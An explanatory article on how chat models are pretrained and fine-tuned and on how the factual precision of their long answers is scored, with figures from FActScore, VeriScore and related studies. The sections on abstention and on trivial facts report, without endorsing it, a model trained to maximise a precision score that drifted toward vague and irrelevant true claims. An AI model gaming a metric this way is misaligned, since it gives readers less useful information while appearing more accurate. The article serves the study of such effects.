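# Factual Reliability of Open-Weight and Closed Chat Models

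## How open-weight and closed chat models are made

A chat model is a computer program that answers written requests in conversation. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs famous, and many people now use them to look things up. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true. A chat model's factual reliability is the extent to which its statements of fact are correct. It depends on what the developers did at each stage of training and on who wrote the training material.

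Every chat model is built on a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The function contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. A "7B" model has roughly seven billion parameters.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is called a base model. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that the company MosaicML trained its 2023 base model on one trillion tokens from ten collections of text, using 440 graphics processors for nine and a half days, at a cost of about $200,000. Each of the three fine-tuned versions cost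 between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars to make from that base model.

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. After "What is the capital of Tanzania?", it may name a city, or it may write more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. The developer collects example requests with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Suppose a request reads "When did Finland join the European Union, and which countries joined with it?" and the answer reads "Finland joined on 1 January 1995, together with Austria and Sweden." The model receives both, but only the answer counts in training. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve fine-tuning datasets, write the quantity that training minimises in this way:

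L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens tⱼ of the answer only.

Each token of the answer adds a penalty, which is larger when the model assigned that token a lower probability based on everything before it. The tokens of the request add no penalty. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is true, so if the writer had put 1996, training would have pushed the model towards 1996 just as hard.

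Many developers then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures the change in each answer's probability against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, to keep the model from drifting too far from that copy.

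In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarises the version that OpenAI researchers made standard. People first write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then rank several outputs of the fine-tuned model, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings as a score. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the chat model to raise that score. Another method, DPO, trains the chat model directly on the rankings, without a reward model. When a program can check the answer, as with sums or computer code, the result can serve as the score.

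Few open-weight chat models of 2023 were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning because open data for reinforcement learning was still rare, whereas OpenAI had used human feedback and reinforcement learning for ChatGPT. Studies from that year therefore often compared models that had one stage of training after pretraining with a model that had several.

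### Which stage supplies the facts

Chat models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. The simplest reason is that pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. Meta's LLaMA base models, released to researchers in February 2023, were trained on between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens. The largest fine-tuning set in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had 150 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many.

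Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, did not improve over the base model and in some cases fell. The fine-tuned models reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy, and raters who did not check the facts missed the difference. A larger base model helped far more than additional fine-tuning data.

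The one exception came when the same researchers fine-tuned on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. Accuracy rose well above the base model's and approached ChatGPT's. So fine-tuning can raise a factual score when the examples closely resemble the test. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the examples taught the model new facts or made it easier to retrieve facts it already had.

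A comparison by Wang and colleagues also suggests that the base model matters. They fine-tuned several base models of about seven billion parameters on the same mixture of data, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Pythia, a family of base models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, scored 34.8%, LLaMA 44.8% and its successor LLaMA-2 49.2%. Their developers had trained them on 0.3, 1 and 2 trillion tokens respectively. The fine-tuning data cannot explain the gap, because it was the same for every model. Token count cannot fully explain it either, because the base models were also trained on different texts.

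Fine-tuning helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. With no worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the mixture raised the 7B LLaMA model's score from 31.5% to 44.8%, but the 65B model's only from 58.7% to 59.2%. Much of the 7B model's gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the 65B model, which had less trouble with the format to begin with, gained almost nothing.

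### Open weights and open data

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its owner's product or programming interface. Gudibande and colleagues describe the users of a closed model as able to send any input but unable to see the training data, the architecture or the probabilities behind each token. In 2023, outside researchers did not even know which base models ChatGPT and GPT-4 were built on, so they could not run experiments that kept the base model fixed and changed the rest.

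Developers who release a model's weights do not always release its training data. The OSAI Index, an online catalogue of how open AI systems are, lists weights and data separately for both the base model and the chat model. Dolly, a chat model from the software company Databricks, has public material in all four categories. Vicuna, a chat model from a group of university researchers, does not. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced the release of the weights but stated that there was "no plan to release the dataset." The Stanford University researchers who made the chat model Alpaca published its data and training recipe immediately, but needed Meta's agreement before they could release the weights.

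An evaluator who has a model's weights can run the same model again a year later and get comparable results. To find out whether a false statement came from the training answers, the evaluator also needs the training data. A licence may also restrict how a model can be used. Meta's licence for LLaMA excluded commercial use, and every model built on LLaMA inherited that restriction.

### The open-weight families of 2023

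Six model families from the spring of 2023 recur in research on factual reliability, largely because *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) included them in an early test. The test measured how many of the statements in model-written biographies were supported by Wikipedia.

| Chat model | Base model | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning data | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, 13B, 65B | LLaMA | 1–1.4 trillion | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
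| Vicuna 7B, 13B | LLaMA | 1 trillion | ShareGPT, about 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT |
| Dolly 12B | Pythia 12B | 300 billion | Dolly, about 15,000 examples | Databricks employees |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | Pythia 12B | 300 billion | Open Assistant (OASST1) | Volunteers, with a small synthetic share |
| MPT Chat 7B | MPT 7B | 1 trillion | ShareGPT, Alpaca, HC3, Evol-Instruct, Anthropic HH | Mixed, largely models |
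| StableLM-tuned 7B | StableLM-base | 800 billion | Alpaca, GPT4All, ShareGPT, Dolly, Anthropic HH | Mixed |

In the table, both families with model-written answers are built on LLaMA, and both with human-written answers are built on Pythia, which was trained on less than a third as much text. If Alpaca turns out more accurate than Dolly, the difference could equally be due to the source of the answers or the strength of the base model.

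The name Dolly can also mislead, because it covers two versions. Databricks (2023) introduced the first, a 6B model on an older base, in March of that year. The second, built on Pythia, followed in April. Min and colleagues tested the second, although they date it to March.

These models are all outdated, but their datasets have lasted longer. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) still lists OASST1 alongside newer collections.

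### How the training answers came about

The invented example about Finland could have entered any of the four main datasets, by a different route each time.

Databricks trained Dolly on prompts and responses written by its own employees in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarising and answering questions. It told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which was allowed only for some categories. Halfway through, employees could also answer colleagues' questions, but were asked to choose ones they could reasonably expect to get right. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, though this may have reduced rigour. The *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* warns that the examples may contain factual errors.

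For OASST1, one volunteer wrote a prompt, such as a question about Finland, and others wrote competing replies. More than 13,500 people contributed to the dataset, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 69,614 of them in the assistant's role. Volunteers often looked things up when writing replies. Other volunteers rated the replies and ranked them against one another, so the dataset can be used for preference tuning as well as supervised fine-tuning. The rating categories Kilcher and colleagues list include quality, helpfulness, creativity and humour, but not factual correctness. An annotator who noticed that a reply was false could still give it a lower quality rating. A small number of very active contributors wrote a large part of the material.

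*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) needed only 175 requests and answers written by people. These served as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which generated 52,000 new requests and their answers for less than $500. Text-davinci-003 would have written both the question about Finland and the date in the reply. The 7B model fine-tuned on this data gave short answers, as text-davinci-003 did. It also hallucinated often, "even compared to text-davinci-003". For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been Dodoma since 1974.

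ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so its questions came from real users. The Vicuna researchers collected about 70,000 of these conversations, removed some unsuitable ones and split up long ones. They kept their version private, so Wang and colleagues used a public reconstruction. Its answers are on average more than five times as long as Alpaca's, which leaves much more room for errors.

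### A person, a stronger model, or the model itself

A chat model can train on answers written by people, by another model, or by itself. Dolly and most of OASST1 are human-written. Model-written data comes from another model, usually a stronger one, as when LLaMA trains on ChatGPT's output. Self-generated data comes from the model being trained, so the same answer counts as model-written if a different model trains on it.

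The same dataset can therefore be self-generated for one model and model-written for another. Self-Instruct, the project whose method Taori and colleagues adapted, prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to write requests and answers and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* accordingly describes Self-Instruct's 82,612 records as self-generated. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the same records, the data was model-written, because a different model, GPT-3, had written it. Baize, a dataset produced by having ChatGPT converse with itself, is also model-written for any other model that trains on it.

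The distinction matters for facts because a person or a stronger model can include information in an answer that the base model never learned. An answer the model generates itself, without an outside source, can contain only what it could already produce, including errors.

In practice the labels are approximate, so an evaluator who wants to trace an error to its author must first check who that was. In OASST1, 8,576 messages, about 5%, are labelled synthetic, and Kilcher and colleagues concede that some volunteers may have used automated tools for the rest. The records for mixed datasets are even less exact. According to Stability AI's official description of StableLM-Tuned-Alpha, GPT-4 wrote the 400,000 answers in GPT4All, but the title of the GPT4All report names GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model.

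## How to score the factual precision of a long answer

A chat model's errors are easy to count in one-word answers but harder to count in a paragraph, where a single sentence can contain a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it does not. Their measure, FActScore, therefore scores each piece of information rather than each sentence.

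### From a biography to a score

The evaluator starts with a list of people who have Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues took theirs from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and spread it evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. The model gets the same request for each person, "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. The evaluator sets aside the replies in which the model declines and splits every other biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker, either a person or another model, then looks for each fact in Wikipedia. The share of supported facts is the factual precision of that answer, and FActScore is the average over all answers:

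f(y) = (atomic facts in answer y that source C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

FActScore(M) = the mean of f(y) over the requests that model M answers

Suppose a model writes biographies of two people, both invented for this example. The first reads "Marta Lindqvist is a Swedish architect, born in Uppsala in 1951, who designed a library in Visby." This splits into five facts: her nationality, her profession, her birthplace, her birth year and the library. Her Wikipedia page gives her birth year as 1953 but supports the other four facts, so the precision is 4/5, or 80%. The second biography, of a little-known cyclist named Tomás Arrieta, contains ten facts, and Wikipedia supports three of them, or 30%. The model's FActScore is the average of the two, (80 + 30)/2 = 55%. Pooling all fifteen facts would give 7/15, or 47%, because the longer and less accurate biography would count for more.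 If the model had declined to write about a third person, its score would still be 55%.

The score depends on the chosen source, so if that source is Wikipedia, a true fact missing from it counts as unsupported. The definition also relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source is consistent. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well for them.

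### What human checkers found

Min and colleagues first had people check the biographies that three commercial systems wrote of 183 people. The systems were InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, and annotators corrected the drafts, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group of freelancers then compared the facts with Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

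InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations were little help in spotting errors, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had a citation and so did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Annotators could also label a fact irrelevant. For example, if a biography wrongly places an actress in a television series, the fact that the series is a television show no longer matters. The published percentages include these facts in the denominator, which lowers the score. Without them, the three systems would score roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI would gain most because it often copied search results unrelated to the person.

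Two annotators labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements were over facts that were open to debate, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, was a producer.

Precision was much lower for less famous people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's halved despite its access to search. An evaluator can therefore change a model's score substantially by choosing different people. Precision also fell towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models mention common facts such as nationality first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A short-answer test would miss those later errors.

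### Replacing the human checker

At $4 each, the 6,500 biographies in Min and colleagues' larger comparison would have cost $26,000 to check by hand, so they built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT does the splitting without human correction. For the checking they compared four methods:

- **Question alone:** a language model receives the fact and the question "True or False?".
- **Question with passages:** the prompt also contains five passages retrieved from the person's Wikipedia page.
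- **Fill-in test:** a different kind of model hides each token of the fact in turn and calculates how probable that token is, given a body of reference text. The fact passes if the average probability is high enough.
- **Combination:** a fact counts as supported only if it passes both the question with passages and the fill-in test.

Either ChatGPT or a small fine-tuned LLaMA model answered the questions. The table shows each method's percentage score for the biographies that people had already checked.

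| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA, question alone | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA, question with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Fill-in test | 57.3 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, combination | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, question alone | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, question with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, combination | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

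Min and colleagues report an error below two percentage points, but no single method achieves that for all three systems. The LLaMA combination's estimates are within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but ten points too low for PerplexityAI. Estimates from ChatGPT with passages are nearly exact for PerplexityAI but five to seven points too high for the other two. Someone testing a new model can't know in advance which method will be more accurate. Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they agree.

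An estimator can also get the average nearly right while misjudging many individual facts. ChatGPT with passages was better than the LLaMA combination at identifying individual unsupported facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected. The LLaMA combination made more mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out in the average. Estimators of this kind are better suited to comparing models than to flagging particular sentences to a reader. When Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with passages, 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence.

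InstructGPT and the original LLaMA weights have since become hard to obtain. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds the procedure to run on any open-weight model from the Hugging Face library. In the recommended version, OLMo, a model with public training data, splits the biographies into individual facts, and Google's open-weight Gemma checks them. Lage and Ostermann applied this version to the biographies that Min and colleagues had already scored. The same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1% when ChatGPT does the checking, 59.9% with the LLaMA combination and 50.1% with OLMo and Gemma.

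The ten models in that comparison rank in almost the same order whichever set of scores is used. The correlation between the new scores and either older set is above 0.99, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose scores are close, swap places under the LLaMA combination. A difference between two models scored the same way can therefore be informative even though neither absolute score means much.

Much of the drop probably comes from how the answers were split into facts. Gemma scored ChatGPT at 60.0% on the human-corrected facts from the 183-person study, close to the human figure, but at only 46.5% on the facts OLMo produced. The OLMo facts came from biographies of a different set of people, but the LLaMA combination's scores suggest that the two sets were about equally hard.

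### Requests that the model declines

FActScore leaves out requests that a model declines. Other researchers give credit for declining, or count it as a failure. A hypothetical model that receives 100 requests, declines 40 and answers 60 with an average precision of 70% would score 70% if the refusals were left out, and 42% if each counted as zero.

| Treatment of the 40 declined requests | Calculation | Score |
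|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in FActScore | 70% over 60 answers | 70% |
| Counted as fully supported | (60 × 70% + 40 × 100%) / 100 | 82% |
| Counted as zero | (60 × 70% + 40 × 0%) / 100 | 42% |

Suppose a second model does equally well on the same 60 requests and answers the other 40 with a precision of 30%. It scores 54% under every rule. The cautious model scores higher than that under two of the rules and lower under the third, so the choice of rule determines which model ranks first.

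Published work differs on how to score refusals. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five papers on training models to be more factual. One of the five used a measure that credits refusals, and another excluded refusals from the denominator. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a reward that gives an admission of uncertainty in reply to a short question the same full credit as a correct answer.

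Min and colleagues used simple rules to recognise refusals, but *FactBench* (2024) found such keyword methods unreliable and used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the replies instead. If a rule misses a refusal, the reply goes on to the splitting stage as if it were a biography.

### How much an answer contains

A model can also raise its precision by writing less. A biography that said only "Marta Lindqvist is an architect" would score 100%. Min and colleagues therefore advise reporting the abstention rate and the average number of atomic facts with every FActScore. In their results, with ChatGPT as the checker, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly equal precision (73.1% and 71.6%), but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography against ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer slightly less often. Multiplying precision, number of facts and response rate gives roughly 39 supported facts per biography requested for GPT-4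 and 22 for ChatGPT.

The same counts show whether a gain in precision came with a loss of correct information. Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, by rewarding an answer only if a checker found no contradiction between it and retrieved documents. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Precision more than doubled, almost entirely because the model made fewer wrong claims. If the number of correct claims had also halved, precision would have stayed about the same and the reader would have had less correct information.

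*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports precision, the number of claims per answer, and the abstention rate together. In one comparison, a Mistral model's precision on biographies was 54.9% with one way of preparing the training data and 66.9% with another. Answers averaged about ten claims in both cases, so brevity does not explain the gain. The abstention rate rose from 26.9% to 32.2%, so greater caution may explain part of the gain.

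In the extreme case, an answer contains no claims to check. One training method that Amatya and colleagues tested reduced most long answers to about one word. The precision of its answers to general factual requests was 10.1% when the researchers counted answers without claims as zero, and 78.1% when they excluded them.

### Beyond biographies

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are only a small part of what users ask about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products, programs and other things from real conversations with chatbots. Of these names, 52% had no Wikipedia page. For each name, they kept the usable pages from the top ten Google results, about six on average. They dropped names without any usable page, so very obscure ones are still missing. They then asked 15 models for a paragraph on each remaining name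 and scored the paragraphs by the FActScore procedure, using the web pages in place of Wikipedia. All eight models in a separate breakdown did worse on names without a Wikipedia page.

Zhao and colleagues report ordinary precision, which leaves out abstentions, and a strict score. An answer gets a strict score of 1 if every fact in it is supported, and 0 if any fact is unsupported or the model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 92.3%, but Haiku answered only 73% of the requests, while GPT-4o answered 95%. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o led with 95.1%, compared with 93.7% for Haiku. Haiku's overall lead came from skipping harder names, as the cautious model did in the invented example.

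GPT-4o's strict score on the same names was only 39.7%. When an answer contains about 27 facts, an error rate of one in twenty means that most answers include a mistake. The strict score is the more relevant of the two for a reader who wants to rely on a whole paragraph. But it is too harsh, because the checker wrongly rejects some facts. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the facts it had rejected for 50 names and found that 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, were not real errors.

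WildHallucinations still tests models on descriptions of named things. Explanations, advice and stories are harder to score because much of their content is neither true nor false. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. A language model processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace "he" with a name. On average it extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from fiction. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a second model uses up to ten search results to judge whether the claim is supported.

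VeriScore also takes length into account. For an answer with S supported claims out of n:

precision P = S/n

recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for that kind of request. With K = 10, the five-claim answer about Marta Lindqvist has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, for a combined score of 0.53. The ten-claim answer about Tomás Arrieta has a precision and recall of 0.3, so its combined score is 0.30. With K = 5, the combined scores rise to 0.80 and 0.40.

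K thus depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing that group moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, so an evaluator should fix K in advance and report it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16.0 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while another averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. These scores don't show whether the longer answers served users better.

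The kind of request affects the score as much as the model does. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact, a set of questions about objects and concepts, but 56.7 on biographies, and the ranking of models also changed with the kind of request. A good FActScore on biographies is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers on history or science are accurate.

VeriScore is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with OpenAI's GPT-5, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version. When these scores count a claim as unsupported, it is usually because evidence is missing and only rarely because evidence contradicts the claim. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

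### Objections to splitting answers into facts

Some statements lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Checking the victory and the reputation separately leaves the link between them unchecked. *TriQua* (2026) describes this loss of context as a primary challenge for the approach. Several later methods, among them SAFE, Molecular Facts and DnDScore, add a step that rewrites each fact so that it can stand alone. This restores names and dates, but not an argument that runs over several sentences. VeriScore keeps such claims whole, but longer claims are more often inconclusive.

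An answer can also be misleading even when each fact in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men called Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the paragraph, so it gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the person it describes doesn't exist. Rewriting each fact to stand alone helps only if the rewrite specifies which Dick Hanley the fact is about.

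Another objection is that the number of pieces is arbitrary. SAFE split the sentence "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world" into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." If the splitter divides true sentences into more claims than false ones, the score goes up. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that splitting the same text into different numbers of claims produces different scores, and that splitting can change what a claim means. The process is also unstable. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

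The argument for splitting an answer finely is that small claims are easier to check. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites an earlier study, WiCE, in which finer claims improved automatic verification, and a later one in which the best claim size depended on the checker. Both findings are compatible with the objection. An evaluator who uses the same splitter and checker for all models still gets the benefit of easier checking, though a model whose style suits the splitter may still have a slight advantage.

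Raters compared SAFE's claims with Song and colleagues' larger ones and preferred the larger ones 93% of the time. To save time and money, however, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking, so the comparison probably makes SAFE look worse than it is.

Trivial facts can also inflate a precision score, because they are almost always true. The facts in WildHallucinations included "The University of Cambridge is a university". *Core* (2024) shows how far this can go by prompting a model to write biographies made of statements such as that a person exists, has a name and can breathe. It proposes counting only informative, non-repeated claims. The problem also arises when a score is used as a training target. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained to maximise precision under VeriScore drifted towards vague generalities and true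 but irrelevant facts.

It is less clear how common irrelevant facts are in ordinary answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers. Amatya and colleagues used a looser test of whether a claim addresses the request, and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies written by models that answered at length. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. Those figures are upper limits, because a model chose which claims to remove and people agreed with only 55% of its removals.

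The choice of evidence matters still more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the order of the models changed. Min and colleagues had found Wikipedia much less limiting. In a small sample of 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, only three had support elsewhere on the web. But their annotators could search all of Wikipedia, while the automatic check used by Amatya and colleagues relied on passages from a single article.

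Automatic checkers probably make models look somewhat less accurate than they are. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. An evaluator who has limited time to check claims by hand will therefore find more of VeriScore's mistakes among the rejected claims.

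## Reading the 2023 comparison of LLaMA, Pythia and OpenAI chat models

In 2023 Min and colleagues used their automatic estimator to score twelve chat models on biographies of 500 people, none of whom had appeared in their smaller, hand-checked study. Two of the models had learned almost entirely from human-written answers, and both scored near the bottom. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that human-written training answers make a model less accurate.

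The table gives the scores obtained with ChatGPT as the checker, as Min (2023) lists them in the notes to the released code. All twelve models date from 2022 and 2023 and have been replaced by newer ones, so the scores are a historical record.

| Chat model | Base model | Who wrote the training answers | FActScore | Facts per answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | 73.1 | 60.8 | 88.2% |
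| ChatGPT | Not published | Not published | 71.6 | 37.0 | 84.2% |
| Alpaca 65B | LLaMA | InstructGPT | 55.6 | 17.1 | 100% |
| InstructGPT | Not published | Not published | 52.8 | 27.7 | 99.8% |
| Alpaca 13B | LLaMA | InstructGPT | 47.7 | 16.6 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaMA | ChatGPT | 46.6 | 50.9 | 76.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA | InstructGPT | 39.7 | 17.4 | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | LLaMA | ChatGPT | 38.9 | 45.6 | 91.0% |
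| MPT Chat 7B | MPT | Largely models | 30.1 | 37.3 | 88.8% |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | Pythia | Volunteers | 25.1 | 39.7 | 100% |
| Dolly 12B | Pythia | Databricks employees | 21.7 | 24.6 | 100% |
| StableLM-tuned 7B | StableLM | Largely models | 17.3 | 38.0 | 66.6% |

Anyone adding a model to this table needs to use the same 500 names and turn off the released program's default penalty for short answers. The penalty lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, which is roughly two sentences. The published scores are plain averages without it.

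Min and colleagues also scored human-written biographies of the same people and found all twelve models substantially less factual than these. However, they took the biographies from DBpedia, a database whose text comes from Wikipedia, and checked them against Wikipedia, which almost guaranteed a high score. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurately a person would write from memory.

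### The lead of the closed models

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored at least 16 points higher on FActScore than Alpaca 65B, the best open-weight model. However, FActScore ignores refusals, and GPT-4 declined 12% of the requests and ChatGPT 16%, while Alpaca 65B answered all of them. If each refusal counted as zero, GPT-4 would score 64.5, ChatGPT 60.3 and Alpaca 65B 55.6. With the LLaMA-based checker, the same calculation gives 52.8, 50.9 and 46.3. Both closed models therefore stay ahead even when refusals count as zero, though ChatGPT's lead falls to about five points.

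InstructGPT is also closed, but it scored slightly lower than Alpaca 65B, even though it generated Alpaca's training answers. Alpaca 65B led by 1.3 to 4.6 points across all three sets of checkers. But its biographies averaged 17 facts, against InstructGPT's 28, and precision tends to fall towards the end of a biography, so a model that stops early has an advantage. By a rough count, InstructGPT gave more supported facts per biography, about 15 to Alpaca's 10.

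OpenAI kept its base models and training data secret, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 and ChatGPT did better because of stronger base models, better training answers or human feedback. It also can't show that keeping a model closed makes it more reliable.

### Larger models on the same training answers

The three Alpaca models provide the cleanest comparison in the table. All three were trained on the same kind of InstructGPT answers, and their scores rose with size, from 39.7 at 7B to 47.7 at 13B and 55.6 at 65B. None declined a request, and each gave about 17 facts per answer, so the gain can't be explained by refusals or shorter answers.

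*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the 7B and 13B base models on 1 trillion tokens each and the 65B model on 1.4 trillion. As far as the published details show, the eight-point gain from 7B to 13B therefore comes from size alone. The further gain at 65B comes with both greater size and 40% more training text.

The larger LLaMA models recalled more facts even before fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues tested the base models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without giving them documents to consult or worked examples. The 7B model answered 50.0% correctly, the 13B model 56.6% and the 65B model 68.2%. The fine-tuned Alpaca versions ranked in the same order.

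Vicuna's score also rose with size, from 38.9 for the 7B version to 46.6 for the 13B version. This evidence is weaker because the 13B version declined 23% of the requests, compared with 9% for the 7B version. Part of its gain may come from skipping people it had little information about.

### The base model changes together with the training answers

To find out whether human-written answers lower precision, an evaluator would compare chat models that differ only in who wrote their answers. Arranging the LLaMA and Pythia models of similar size by base model and author shows that Min and colleagues' set contains no such pair:

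| Base model | Answers written by OpenAI models | Answers written by people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Alpaca 47.7, Vicuna 46.6 | None tested |
| Pythia 12B | None tested | Oasst-pythia 25.1, Dolly 21.7 |

Let B be the number of points a chat model gains if its developer replaces Pythia with LLaMA. Let D be the number it gains if the developer replaces human-written answers with model-written ones. If the two effects simply add up, the gap between Alpaca 13B and Oasst-pythia gives

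B + D = 47.7 − 25.1 = 22.6

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If B is 22.6 and D is 0, it made no difference who wrote the answers, whereas if B is 0 and D is 22.6, human-written answers account for the whole gap. B could also be 30 and D −7.4, in which case human-written answers improved precision and the weaker base model hid the improvement. The scores therefore don't even show whether human-written answers raised or lowered precision. The two effects may also not be additive, since the same answers could affect a weak base model and a strong one differently.

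Changing the checker alters the size of the gap between Alpaca 13B and Oasst-pythia but doesn't separate the causes of that gap. Alpaca 13B leads by 19.5 points with the LLaMA-based checker and by 13.8 points with Lage and Ostermann's open-weight checker.

A model in either empty cell would help, such as LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on Dolly's examples. Wang and colleagues trained that model but tested it on benchmarks other than FActScore.

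The results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU also suggest that B is well above zero. LLaMA 7B scored ten points higher than a Pythia model of similar size fine-tuned on the same data, which put it about twice as far above random guessing. But an exam score doesn't convert into points of factual precision, so this result can't be used in the equation to calculate D.

### How Meta and EleutherAI pretrained their models

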